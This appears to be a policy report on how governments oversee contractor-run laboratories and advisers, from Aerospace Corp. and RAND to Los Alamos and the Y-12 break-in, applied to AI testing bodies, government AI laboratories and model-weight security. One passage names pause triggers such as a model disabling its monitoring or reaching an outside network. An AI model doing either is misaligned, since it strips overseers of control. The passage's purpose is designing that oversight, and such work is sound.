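SAIC offered to put about 400 Aerospace experts in a separate advisory unit and to stay out of any programme they worked on. It also promised the Air Force $167 million in savings over five years. But TRW and Hughes protested that they had shared confidential information with Aerospace for years, as Washington Technology (1997) reported. TRW itself had once owned an adviser that its rivals distrusted. The Pentagon blocked the merger in November. The Air Force's reason was that the merger would harm Aerospace's role as a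 trusted agent, according to Aviation Week's *USAF rejects SAIC/Aerospace Corp. merger plans*.

Some people thought the Air Force was too strict. A draft report from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, argued that consulting firms such as McKinsey see their clients' sensitive data and strategic decisions while pursuing profits elsewhere. Aldridge, who had supported the merger, called this "a pretty naive conclusion". Aerospace worked far more closely with the companies that might become its rivals than a consultant normally does.

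Aldridge's view is more convincing. SAIC's separate unit could have kept the experts away from bids, but it could not have made TRW willing to share its next design with a competitor's subsidiary. Such promises also depend on the company disclosing its other business. SAIC later paid $1.5 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it knowingly had prohibited conflicts of interest while working for the US nuclear regulator, according to the Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million to Resolve Alleged*.

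### Weak checks and complaints from industry

The Pentagon was less careful about everyday conflicts of interest than about the merger. The summary of GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) calls the Pentagon's controls on objectivity "sparse and inadequate". The body of the report is milder, saying that the Pentagon considered the risk of bias low, gave little general guidance and left each sponsor to design its own safeguards, with uneven results. The Center for Naval Analyses required every employee to file a conflict-of-interest statement each year. MITRE's agreement with the Pentagon said only that MITRE would avoid putting its staff in such conflicts.

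Trustees' ties to industry were a particular weakness. In fiscal 1993 the 141 trustees of the Defense Department's centers had ties to 447 private firms, and 51 of these ties were with the department's 100 largest contractors. One person was a trustee of two centers and had links to four companies, including a major weapons producer. The trustees had disclosed their affiliations, but the contracting officers for nine of ten centers, who were best placed to notice a problem, did not personally know about them. None of this proves that anyone gave biased advice.

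The centers' parent organisations also wanted to take on other work. MITRE proposed an affiliate for commercial and other non-FFRDC work, but the Pentagon refused. In 1996 MITRE's trustees instead split off a company with its own board and officers. Neither company could subcontract work to the other, so that staff and knowledge from defence projects would not pass between them.

Private firms complained that the centers were taking business from them. Critics in Congress had made the same charge in 1960, calling the centers subsidised, untaxed competitors. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, later argued that officials used the centers because it was quicker than holding a competition. The Pentagon's inspector general found some evidence for this when examining 229 projects at the centers. About 30 percent of the officials who had requested the work said that ease and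 speed had influenced them.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the charge of unfair competition could not be entirely refuted. Work that went to a center never came up for bids. A sponsor can reduce this unfairness by giving the center only the tasks that need its independence. The Pentagon tried to limit the centers to such tasks in the mid-1990s, but the sponsors GAO spoke to said they had found little or no work that belonged elsewhere.

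### Independence from the sponsor

A nonprofit adviser may have nothing to sell and still depend on the agency that pays it. After RAND failed to support the Air Force's position on the B-70, an expensive new bomber, the Air Force cut RAND's 1961 budget in half, to $7 million. The Pentagon restored the money before the budget went to Congress, but relations remained difficult for years.

The Army went further and tried to remove Ellis Johnson, the head of its Operations Research Office. Johns Hopkins University, which managed the study center, refused to dismiss him. In 1961 the two sides agreed to end the contract. The Army transferred the staff and research, but not Johnson, to a new body called the Research Analysis Corporation, or RAC, which one senior employee joked stood for "Relax and Cooperate".

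Having several clients can make an adviser less dependent on any one of them. RAND did much work for the Secretary of Defense and for civilian agencies, so it could survive the Air Force's displeasure, though the Air Force complained that it no longer had RAND's full loyalty. The Bell Report, a 1962 government review, concluded that this arrangement could work for study centers but that systems engineering organizations were most useful when they served one client. Aerospace needed to know a single customer's programs in great detail, so it was well protected from the manufacturers but much more exposed to pressure from the Air Force.

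### How to separate an adviser

The cases suggest an order for the work, because a new body needs money before it can hire and access before it can advise.

1. The sponsor decides which tasks need an independent body and leaves the others with the parent company.
2. The sponsor asks the parent to cooperate. If the parent refuses, the sponsor can set up a new organisation and recruit people individually.
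3. Outsiders create a nonprofit with its own trustees, who disclose their business ties to the officials managing the contract.
4. The sponsor or a foundation provides enough cash for the first year, including the cost of offices and equipment.
5. The sponsor secures the new body's right to see what it needs at every company it will examine.
6. Employees get firm offers, with comparable pay and credit for past service, and reasonable time to decide.
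7. The parent finishes any urgent projects under a contract with an end date.
8. The sponsor bars the new body from selling products or merging with a seller, and lifts any such restrictions on the parent.

The bar on selling is last in the list because the parent may still be doing advisory work during the handover. The new body should accept this bar in its founding documents, long before anyone makes an attractive offer.

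### A testing team leaves an AI company

Suppose an AI company has a team that checks whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the government wants this team to test every company's models. The other companies would be foolish to give unreleased models to a competitor's employees, so the team would have to leave the company.

The new body should not take all of the company's testers. The company needs some of them while it is training a model, just as TRW needed engineers to finish Minuteman. The new body could compare companies' models and advise the government on them, and the company could keep doing its routine checks during development. Some testers would also prefer to stay close to the research.

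Equity would be harder to settle than pensions were in 1960. A tester who still owns shares in the old company could gain if its models pass and a rival's fail. Everyone who joins the new body should therefore sell their shares in all AI companies before testing begins. If the company is private, it may have to buy the shares back or allow a sale to outside investors. A stock market listing would make selling simpler. A blind trust would not help much at first, because the testers would know what they had put in it.

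Employees may also have been counting on shares they would receive only if they stayed, and losing these could be the main reason good people refuse to move. The sponsor or a foundation could replace part of the value with fixed cash payments over several years. If the old company contributes, it should pay the whole amount when the employee leaves, and the amount should not depend on its later share price. Annual payments from the company would give it influence over people who are judging its products, as would a guaranteed right to return to the old job.

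The team would lose its access to models on the day it left the company. As insiders, its members might have been able to test unfinished models, switch off their safeguards and question the people who trained them. A public version of the model would be a poor substitute. The new body would need written rights to insider access, on the same terms at every company, and a duty to keep what it learned secret. Its staff would also have to keep their former employer's secrets from the other companies.

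The Air Force could demand such access for Aerospace because it was buying the missiles. The government has less leverage over AI companies, which have many other customers. It could put access clauses in its purchasing contracts, but a company might decide that the contract was not worth it. Voluntary agreements would be quicker to arrange, but a company could withdraw from them after a bad result. Congress could make access compulsory, which would be the most reliable solution but probably the slowest. Moving the team before at least two or three companies had signed would be a mistake, because the testers could end up independent but have no models to test.

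The government should fund the new body, with a foundation loan if the first appropriation is late. The old company should not pay for the new body's work or lend it computers, since it could withdraw either. If Congress wants the industry to bear the cost, it could charge all the companies by a fixed formula and let the sponsor distribute the money. An agency impatient to use a new model could treat its testers as the Air Force treated RAND over the B-70, so the money would be safer in a multi-year appropriation to an agency that was not planning to buy the models.

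## Directing the mission without running the laboratory

A sponsor that hires an operator must get the work it wants from people it does not employ. In principle, the government decides what a laboratory should achieve and the operator decides how to achieve it. In *Executive Report*, the findings of a commission ordered by Congress, Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015) describe this division as the basis of the Energy Department's laboratories. They also say that relations between the department and many of its laboratories have deteriorated.

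The sponsor of an AI laboratory might ask for a reliable way to tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The operator would hire the biologists, design the tests and divide up the computing time. The sponsor would have no reason to write the test questions, but it would need someone who could tell if they were too easy.

The line between "what" and "how" is sometimes unclear. At Hanford, DuPont's engineers chose the coolant, but General Groves settled the dispute over heavy-water reactors, which could have taken people away from the main job. A technical choice becomes the sponsor's business when it greatly changes the cost, the timing or the danger.

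### The sponsor's tools

The most powerful tool is the budget. The Energy Department's laboratories receive their money in many separate accounts, and managers generally cannot move it between them. This keeps the laboratories to the programmes that Congress chose, but makes it harder to follow up an unexpected result. Laboratory directors can spend a small share on research of their own choosing. *Turning the Page* (2013), a joint report by ITIF and two other think tanks, cites government studies that found these projects were often the most productive. The 2015 commission wanted Congress to restore the limit on such spending to 6 percent of a laboratory's budget.

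Sponsors also approve the work itself. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, sends each contractor a yearly authorisation listing its tasks, but GAO found that NNSA struggled to issue these by the start of the fiscal year. At the Defense Department, the main sponsor must approve all of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract, according to Gallo.

Congress also limits the staff time that Defense Department FFRDCs may spend each year on the department's work, so officials must decide which tasks matter most. They told GAO in 2018 that demand was much higher than the limit and that some work had to wait until later years. A limit on staff time would be a weak control on an AI laboratory, where a small team can use a huge amount of computing. A limit on computing time would work better.

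Each year the sponsor also writes a performance plan and grades the operator against it. The Energy Department grades its ten science laboratories on a common report card that covers areas such as worker safety, leadership and budgeting. In 2013 NNSA replaced detailed targets with five broad objectives for all its contractors, plus some extra ones for each site. Broad objectives give the operator more freedom but make the grade easier to dispute.

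The grade helps set the award fee, a payment above cost that rises or falls with performance. A high enough grade can also extend the operator's contract. Officials can cut the fee to penalize an operator without replacing it, and NNSA has done so, including at Los Alamos. But the think tanks found that the difference between a good grade and a mediocre one was worth very little compared with a laboratory's research funding. They thought the prospect of looking worse than other laboratories mattered more to operators.

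Officials can also be reluctant to impose the penalty. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015), the NNSA official in charge of fees gave two contractors extensions in 2012 although their recommended scores were too low to qualify, raising one contractor's score and waiving the minimum for the other. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reports that the operators of Idaho National Laboratory and NNSA's Kansas City plant consistently earned more than 90 percent of their available fees. They may have deserved it, but GAO also found that the reviews needed better cost information, without which it is hard to say whether good work was worth the price.

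The think tanks wanted to make the annual grade more important. The commission wanted to abolish award fees at the laboratories, pay a fixed fee at competitive rates, and reward or penalize management in other ways. The commission's proposal seems better for research, where a useful negative result can look like failure. It would work only if the sponsor were willing to use those penalties, such as taking decisions away from a careless operator.

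Finally, the sponsor keeps its own employees in field offices at or near the sites. In September 2014, NNSA had about 1,600 federal employees, including those at headquarters, and its contractors had more than 34,000. That is over twenty contractor employees for each federal one, so a field office has to choose what to examine.

### Two kinds of oversight

NNSA uses the term transaction-based oversight for direct checks of particular activities, such as a field office inspecting a workshop for hazards. In its strictest form, an official must approve a decision before the operator can act. In systems-based oversight, officials read the operator's own accident reports and otherwise rely on its contractor assurance system, which is the set of procedures and records the operator uses to find its own problems, rank them by seriousness and fix them.

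The Energy Department has been moving towards the second approach since 2002. Under a 2011 policy, NNSA officials were to combine the two based on how dangerous an activity was, how far they could trust the operator's system and how well the operator had performed before. Nuclear safety and security would always need direct checks.

### The case against constant approval

*Turning the Page* came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation. These think tanks rarely agree on the role of government, which makes their shared complaint of micromanagement more persuasive. *Turning the Page* traced the problem to pressure from Congress and the public in the 1980s to reduce waste, and to safety and security failures in the 1990s. The department responded to trouble at one laboratory with new rules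 for all of them. After a ladder incident, for example, it made every laboratory follow a new ladder-safety protocol, with compulsory courses that went beyond the national workplace rules.

The department's site offices also delayed research partnerships, adding an average of 16 days to agreements with industry, according to a study cited by ITIF. That figure excludes the time laboratories spent preparing the paperwork. An executive at Dow Chemical complained that changing the direction of research his company sponsored at Argonne National Laboratory required approval from the laboratory, the University of Chicago and the department. A 16-day delay is tolerable in a project that lasts years, but similar delays in hiring, travel and purchasing would add up.

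The 2015 commission wanted each laboratory and the department to agree on a yearly operating plan. Laboratories would get clearly defined authority in exchange for openness and good results, and those that had not earned the department's trust would remain under closer control. Ordinary federal, state and industry standards would replace the department's own rules for unclassified work without serious hazards. NNSA had already tried something similar at its Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. In a 2008 review, the department credited the changes with saving nearly $14 million, but GAO reports that most other NNSA sites do more hazardous work.

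### The case against trusting the operator's system

*Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, rejects the commission's main conclusion. POGO points out that the three nuclear weapons laboratories accounted for two-thirds of the financial penalties in the laboratory system over twenty years. These laboratories are also among the largest and do some of the most dangerous work, so the figure does not prove that their managers were worse, but it does suggest that these laboratories were a poor place to begin reducing oversight.

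An assurance system may also identify a problem that nobody then fixes. In 2012, intruders reached the area around a uranium store at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. The contractor had already correctly recorded a growing backlog of repairs to security equipment. Federal officials there believed they could not order the repairs because the contractor had identified the problem and taken temporary measures, such as sending a guard to look at an area where the equipment was faulty.

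The same weakness appears in GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), which examined three contractors that clean up nuclear sites. Federal field offices had declared the assurance systems at Hanford and Idaho effective, but nobody had defined "effective". At Hanford, the contractor's own review of 33 serious issues found that it had closed 13 improperly and without enough documentation. The Idaho contractor recorded 15 incidents in eight months that risked exposing workers to too much radiation. An official there said this could count as a success, because the system eventually exposed the trend, or as a failure, because it took 15 incidents to do so.

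At Los Alamos, an internal review in 2023 found that the clean-up contractor's managers pressed staff to classify problems as minor. In its fee decision for the same year, the government listed better participation in the assurance system among the contractor's strengths. GAO found no evidence that any of the three contractors had lost part of its fee because of a poor assurance system. Headquarters had not done its planned assessments of the field offices since 2020, and officials expected to rely more on assurance systems because of staff shortages.

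An operator has an interest in presenting its work favourably, so a field office needs people who can check a sample of its records against what happened. Even the 2015 commission, which wanted less direct control, said many laboratories had to improve their systems.

Since 1990, GAO has listed the Energy Department's contract management as at high risk of waste, fraud and mismanagement. It narrowed the listing in 2009 to NNSA and the office in charge of nuclear clean-up, and later to their major contracts and projects. This narrowing helps reconcile the critics of micromanagement, who have a good case at laboratories that do ordinary open science, with the watchdogs, who are right to worry about sites where a mistake could be very expensive or kill someone. The department went wrong by applying similar rules to both kinds of site.

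### Experts on the government's side

In 1962 a group of senior officials under David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, warned about the government's growing dependence on contractors. By then, more than 80 percent of federally financed research and development took place outside the government. Their study, the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development*, is known as the Bell Report.

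The group supported contracting, and thought contractor-operated facilities gave the government most of the control it would have over its own laboratories, with more flexibility in staffing. But it insisted that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress must decide what work to do, who would do it, when and at what cost, and must be able to supervise the work and judge the results. Otherwise, outside technical advice would become "de facto technical decisionmaking". The Defense Department had already come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees do the work of senior officials.

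The Bureau of the Budget warned that a series of sensible decisions to hire outsiders could gradually leave the government unable to manage its own research. The pay gap between officials and contractors' staff made the problem worse. The Bureau wanted higher federal salaries, and more challenging work for the government's own laboratories so that officials would have sources of advice other than contractors. Kennedy (1962) urged Congress to reform federal pay that session.

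The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisory body, largely agreed. But its report *Government In-House Laboratories* (1962) warned that the remedy, "effective technical supervision", could become so rigid that the government would tell contractors exactly what to do. This might suit a production contract, but in research it would drive away creative people.

The 2013 complaints suggest that the Board was right to worry, although more expertise probably did not cause them. An official who understands an experiment can tell which details matter and leave the rest alone, but one who doesn't can still count signatures and missed deadlines, and may ask for more signatures and deadlines to be safe.

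NNSA did not know whether it had enough qualified people. In 2013 its field offices, worried that they could not do all the oversight expected of them, asked headquarters to study the question. Headquarters began a review but never finished it, and by 2015 the data were too old to use. The agency also went from January 2013 to April 2014 without a Senate-confirmed leader. The 2015 commission recommended that officials spend time working at the laboratories, and that laboratory staff spend time working for the department. This would give officials recent technical experience, though they would need the confidence to criticise people they had worked with.

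### When a laboratory shapes the policy it serves

A laboratory that knows more than its sponsor will influence the sponsor's decisions, which can be very useful. RAND helped the Air Force by declining to support the B-70 bomber, though this was unwelcome. RAND had no aircraft to sell, and the Air Force remained free to ignore its advice and argue for the bomber.

A weapons laboratory is in a more awkward position when it advises on nuclear testing. Its scientists are among the few people who can judge whether old warheads would still work without tests, but they also make their living designing and testing warheads. If they tell a president that testing must continue, the president cannot easily separate their scientific judgment from their interest in continuing that work.

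The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, and the weapons laboratories moved to maintaining the existing warheads under a new programme, which gave them plenty of work. A sponsor that wants honest advice about ending an activity should offer the laboratory other work before asking for that advice.

A laboratory's influence becomes loss of control when the sponsor can no longer reject its advice, or when the laboratory goes around the sponsor. A sponsor may be unable to reject advice because nobody else understands the subject, so a second laboratory may be worth its cost. The 2015 commission thought competing programmes were valuable in the early stages of research, and that the department should consider combining them once it could identify the best approach. It also wanted to keep the weapons laboratories' capabilities in separate facilities, while POGO thought consolidation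 would save money and make the laboratories easier to manage. Both may be right, but a merged laboratory would leave officials without an equally well-informed rival to consult.

POGO says that Sandia repeatedly and illegally used taxpayers' money to lobby the federal government, an example of a laboratory going around its sponsor. A laboratory director should be free to tell the sponsor, or a congressional committee that asks, that a policy is mistaken, but should not use the sponsor's money to campaign for a different decision.

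The sponsor should also hear from people below the director, including critics, as Roy Woodruff was at Livermore. If scientists can send written disagreements directly to the field office, officials are less likely to mistake management's view for the whole laboratory's.

### Steering an AI laboratory

Some decisions about an AI laboratory could easily be written into a contract, but others would depend on results that nobody could predict when signing it. Those decisions would need an official on site who could understand the results.

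| Decision | What a contract can settle | What an official on site must judge |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | The model's purpose, a limit on computing time, and abilities that need separate approval | Whether a change in training is producing a different kind of model from the one the sponsor ordered |
| When to stop a training run | Events that require a pause, and who may order one | Whether an unexpected result is dangerous |
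| Whom to give a model to | A list of approved recipients and their security duties | Whether a new recipient needs the model weights or only supervised use |
| How much safety research to fund | A minimum share of staff and computing time | Whether the work is useful and really concerns safety |

A yearly authorisation would be too slow for deciding what to train, especially if it arrived late. The sponsor could instead approve each large training run and let the operator conduct smaller experiments without approval. But the limit could not depend on size alone, because a small round of extra training might turn a model for chemistry research into one that could plan a dangerous synthesis. The contract would also have to name abilities that need approval however small the training run.

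Slow approvals would be expensive. At the Paducah project's price, a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $30 million a day, spread over five years. A 16-day delay, the average for industry agreements, would waste almost $500 million if the whole campus stood idle. The real loss should be smaller, because the buildings would last longer than five years and the chips could do other work during the delay. Even so, the savings would soon justify a high salary for an official who could approve routine changes the same day.

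The contract should be clearest about the authority to stop a run. It could require an immediate pause if a model disabled its monitoring, gained access to an outside network, or passed an agreed threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. It should also let the official order a pause for reasons it doesn't list. To avoid repeating the mistake at Y-12, it should state that the official can intervene even when the operator has already recorded the problem and started work on it.

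The operator's fee should not depend on finishing a run by a certain date, because its managers would then lose money by reporting a bad result. The managers should be able to stop a run without permission. Restarting it should require the official's agreement, since by then there would be time to examine what happened.

The sponsor has good reason to approve each new recipient of a model's weights individually, even if the check takes a few weeks, because the laboratory cannot reliably take back weights after someone has copied them. Supervised use on the laboratory's own computers is easier to end, so the sponsor could let the operator approve it under general rules and inspect a sample of cases afterwards.

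Funding for safety research seems the easiest requirement to write into a contract. The sponsor could reserve a fifth of the computing time for it and check the computers' records. But an operator short of resources might relabel ordinary work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, as safety research. Some of that work would qualify, so an official with research experience would have to read the proposals and results, perhaps with help from scientists at a rival laboratory.

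The operator would still need an assurance system, because a few officials could not read every record from thousands of experiments. The sponsor should define success in advance, which the Energy Department failed to do for its clean-up contractors. The sponsor could secretly plant known faults in test models and measure how long the operator took to find and report them. It could then let an operator that quickly found most of the faults run more experiments without approval, but would need to assign more inspectors to one that missed them.

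## Protecting secrets at contractor-run sites

A laboratory can do the work its sponsor wants and still lose the results to a foreign government. Since 1943 the contractor-run weapons sites have had to guard against spies on the staff, employees who mishandle secret files, and outsiders who get past the fences. They have had failures of all three kinds, most famously at Los Alamos and Y-12.

### Spies on the wartime staff

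The Soviet Union had several informants at wartime Los Alamos. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who arrived in August 1944 with a group of British scientists. He worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium and set off a nuclear explosion. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it. He confessed to British investigators in January 1950.

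Theodore Hall, an American physicist, had come to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. He offered to help the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1944 because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its evidence came from Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers had secretly deciphered. Prosecutors never charged him, and the public did not learn what he had done until the 1990s.

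It is hard to blame the University of California for either man, because the Army handled security checks and relied on the British government's assurances about Fuchs. Making everyone join the Army would not have solved the problem, since another informant, David Greenglass, was a soldier. He worked as a machinist at the laboratory and passed on sketches of the bomb's explosive parts.

Stricter secrecy inside the laboratory might have limited the damage. Groves wanted each group to know only what its work required, but Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists discussed the whole problem. The meetings probably sped up the work, but they also let informants learn more about the bomb. An AI laboratory would face the same choice, because restricting researchers to one part of a training method would limit what each could leak but also keep them from improving the method as a whole.

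### Tapes, hard drives and missing disks

By the 1990s Los Alamos kept much of its knowledge on computers, and one person could copy in minutes what Fuchs had to memorise or write down. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, came under suspicion after the CIA obtained a Chinese document in 1995 with details of the W-88, a modern American warhead. Investigators never showed that Lee had given China anything, but they found that he had copied computer codes for simulating nuclear weapons from the secure network to an unsecured one, and then onto portable tapes.

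The government charged Lee with 59 offences in December 1999 and held him in solitary confinement for nine months, but its case collapsed. An FBI agent admitted that important testimony about Lee's conduct was wrong. Weapons experts disagreed about how much the files would help another country, and officials had raised the classification of many of the files only after Lee copied them. In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information. The judge released him and apologised for his treatment.

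Both the prosecution and the computer security failed. Nobody stopped Lee while he copied the codes, and investigators never recovered several of the tapes, which he said he had destroyed. The search for a spy drew attention away from this simpler security problem. Many people outside Los Alamos had access to information about the W-88, so the leak may have come from somewhere else.

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff checked a vault and found two hard drives missing. The drives held weapons data for an emergency team that would disable a stolen or home-made nuclear bomb. Managers took about three weeks to tell the Energy Department. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked. Investigators found no evidence of spying, but they could not easily trace the drives because staff did not have to sign them out.

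The most expensive incident began in July 2004, when Los Alamos reported that two classified disks were missing, though the disks did not exist. In the same month, a laser accident partly blinded an undergraduate student. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped all but critical work. The laboratory fired two employees who, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks without taking an inventory.

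The Los Alamos stand-down lasted seven months, but most activities resumed much sooner. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), managers sorted 384 activities by risk. Almost all of the 341 low-risk ones, such as administration and unclassified computing, had resumed by mid-August. Most of the 18 riskiest resumed between October and February. The $370 million often cited as the cost of the stand-down was NNSA's upper limit, which treated a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted. The laboratory estimated $121 million but left out most support costs. GAO accepted neither figure because the laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time.

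During the shutdown, teams found more than 3,400 safety and security problems. The laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 vaults run by specialist staff. Reducing and consolidating the collection was probably more valuable than searching for the missing disks, because a loss can be noticed sooner when there are fewer copies in fewer places.

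The government paid for nearly all of the shutdown. Greg Walden, a Republican congressman, called this "outrageous" because the university had not done the job it was hired to do, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos laboratory shutdown cost up to $367 million* (2005). NNSA later moved to refuse $14.3 million of the costs. But an operator that had to pay for every shutdown would be slow to order one. A sponsor would do better to repay the cost of stopping work and cut the operator's fee for the failures that made the shutdown necessary.

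A consortium that included the university took over in June 2006, but the incidents continued. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006. Spending did not guarantee protection either. Lobsenz's *Despite Big Spending, Los Alamos Cyber Weaknesses Remain* reports that the laboratory had spent $433 million on its classified computer network since 2001, but only about a tenth of that went to its core cyber security programme.

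### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012. Early on 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists cut through three fences and reached the wall of the uranium storage building. One of them was an 82-year-old nun (Liang, *Security Snafu*, 2012). The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how they got that far.

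The trouble began years earlier, during the store's construction, when NNSA dropped plans for an extra barrier to slow intruders. Some officials told the inspectors that the building was secure enough without it, and others said NNSA wanted to save money. In December 2011 NNSA told the site to plan for less security funding, so the guard company ended its nightly interior patrols and reduced others. Repairs to existing equipment also fell behind while maintenance workers installed new equipment under an $85 million security programme.

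A fixed camera that covered the activists' route had been out of order for about six months. Y-12 did not classify cameras as critical, so staff could postpone the repair. When staff tested security devices, they checked only that a signal arrived, not that every function worked. One function that had failed would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone if it had been working, but nobody knew how long it had been out of service.

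Alarms went off that night, but no guard went promptly to investigate. An officer inside the store looked for intruders with a movable camera. The rules forbade this because an intruder might watch the camera turn and stay out of view. The camera showed the activists, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When guards heard hammering on the wall, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who often arrived at odd hours without warning.

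The guard who finally drove to the store stayed in his vehicle briefly, talking to a supervisor on a mobile phone. He told investigators that he did not notice the activists until they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or stop them from taking things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control.

The guard lost his job. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* argues that he was the only person who had done his job and caught the intruders. The inspector general's account shows that this is too generous, but the activists had already cut all three fences when he arrived. He was not to blame for the broken camera, the cancelled patrols or the silenced alarm.

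Splitting security between two contracts made these mistakes more likely. A company led by Babcock & Wilcox operated the site and managed its security equipment, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. The guard company raised many concerns about the new equipment and recommended delaying some of it, but the operator's project manager decided that many of the concerns could wait. Guards also started their shifts without knowing which devices were broken.

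The operator and federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither worked out what the faults together meant for the security of a particular area. NNSA's site office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and senior officials thought Y-12 was one of their best sites. Some officials who knew repairs were needed believed they had no power to order them.

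After the break-in, NNSA made the site operator responsible for the guards as well as the cameras, and demanded that the company explain why it should keep its contract. Other weaknesses remained. That same year, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, an inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in the vehicle of a guard official who was escorting him, and federal officials had to rewrite the test. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that in 2015 the inspector general found Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still had no comprehensive method for managing its security systems together.

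### Whom the official reviews blamed

In March 1999, amid allegations that China had obtained secrets about American warheads, President Clinton asked for a review of security at the weapons laboratories. Former senator Warren Rudman led a four-person panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999). In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five sites. The panel concluded that the Energy Department embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

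The panel found that the laboratories had little regard for security and were sometimes hostile to it. At the department that sponsored them, overlapping lines of authority left nobody clearly accountable, and officials resisted even a direct order from the president to improve. Reforms also tended to lapse when administrations changed. A task force had drawn up a list of security improvements in December 1990, but the next administration had other priorities, according to Government Executive's *President's panel blasts DOE 'insolence' on security* (1999).

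The panel decided that the department could not reform itself. It proposed putting the weapons work into either a semi-autonomous agency within the department or a fully independent one, like NASA. Its members disagreed about which was better, but all opposed giving the laboratories to the Defense Department.

Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency that autumn, and NNSA began work in March 2000. Clinton at first weakened the separation by having the energy secretary also run NNSA. The hard drives disappeared from Los Alamos two months after the new agency opened, and the 2004 shutdown and the break-in at Y-12 followed. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress concluded that the reform had failed to produce the effective organisation Congress wanted.

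Creating a new agency, NNSA, clearly was not enough to protect secrets, though its record does not show that the old structure was better. Rudman's panel had warned that the attitudes of the people running the laboratories would matter more than laws or management charts. At Y-12, the more immediate problem was confusion over authority. Even a guard or an official who cared about security needed to know who could order a repair and who would be held responsible if it was not made.

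### Whether another owner would do better

These failures do not prove that contractors guard secrets worse than civil servants or private companies do. The Energy Department's sites have an inspector general, and GAO and congressional committees publish much of what goes wrong there. Intelligence agencies keep many of their failures secret, companies may have no duty to report theirs, and no organization has records of the spies it never detected.

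Government employees have caused serious losses. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI sold secrets to Moscow for years. In August 2007, despite military discipline and direct government control, an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about a day and a half.

Rudman's panel compared the Energy Department with NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort". NASA and DARPA had made scientific progress with a respectable security record. The comparison is weak because neither agency designs nuclear weapons, a particular target of foreign spies. It also gives little support for blaming contractors, since NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is contractor-run too.

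Y-12 and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, are a closer comparison. NNSA sponsored both, and Babcock & Wilcox led the operating company at each in 2012. But Pantex classified its cameras as critical and required federal approval before guards could stand in for broken equipment. Under the same rules, officials at Y-12 would have had to deal with the broken camera much sooner. This suggests that security can differ in important ways between sites with the same kind of owner and operator. It does not prove that Pantex's guards would have done better, because Pantex had no similar break-in.

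### Guarding model weights and ideas

Stealing model weights would be more like copying Lee's files than taking uranium from Y-12. The original stays where it is, so the owner may not notice the theft. The weights of a very large model can fit on a few portable drives. A laboratory can ban such drives and limit the number of people and machines with access. It can also restrict how quickly data leaves its network, so that copying a whole model could take days and someone would have time to notice.

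Computers normally have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, which gives thieves another chance to steal them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists what would most improve AI security. They ranked hardware that protects weights and code while a model is running fourth in importance, and tamper-resistant modules for weights eighth. A laboratory with no public customers could protect its weights more easily than an AI company, because it could keep them on fewer machines and in fewer places.

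Ideas are harder to protect. A valuable training method might take only a few sentences to explain, so Fuchs and Hall are better precedents here than Lee. Restrictions on data transfers would not stop a researcher from describing the method to a friend or a new employer. A classified laboratory could threaten former employees with prosecution, but it would also have to stop its current staff from discussing the method with outside scientists. A company might also discover the method independently. It would probably make sense to classify only a few methods and put most of the effort into protecting the weights.

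### AI company security and classified sites

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by skilled professionals |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
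| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The RAND researchers thought that level 5 was out of reach at the time and would need help from the government's security agencies. The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. The standard was below level 4, and its protection against insiders was below level 3.

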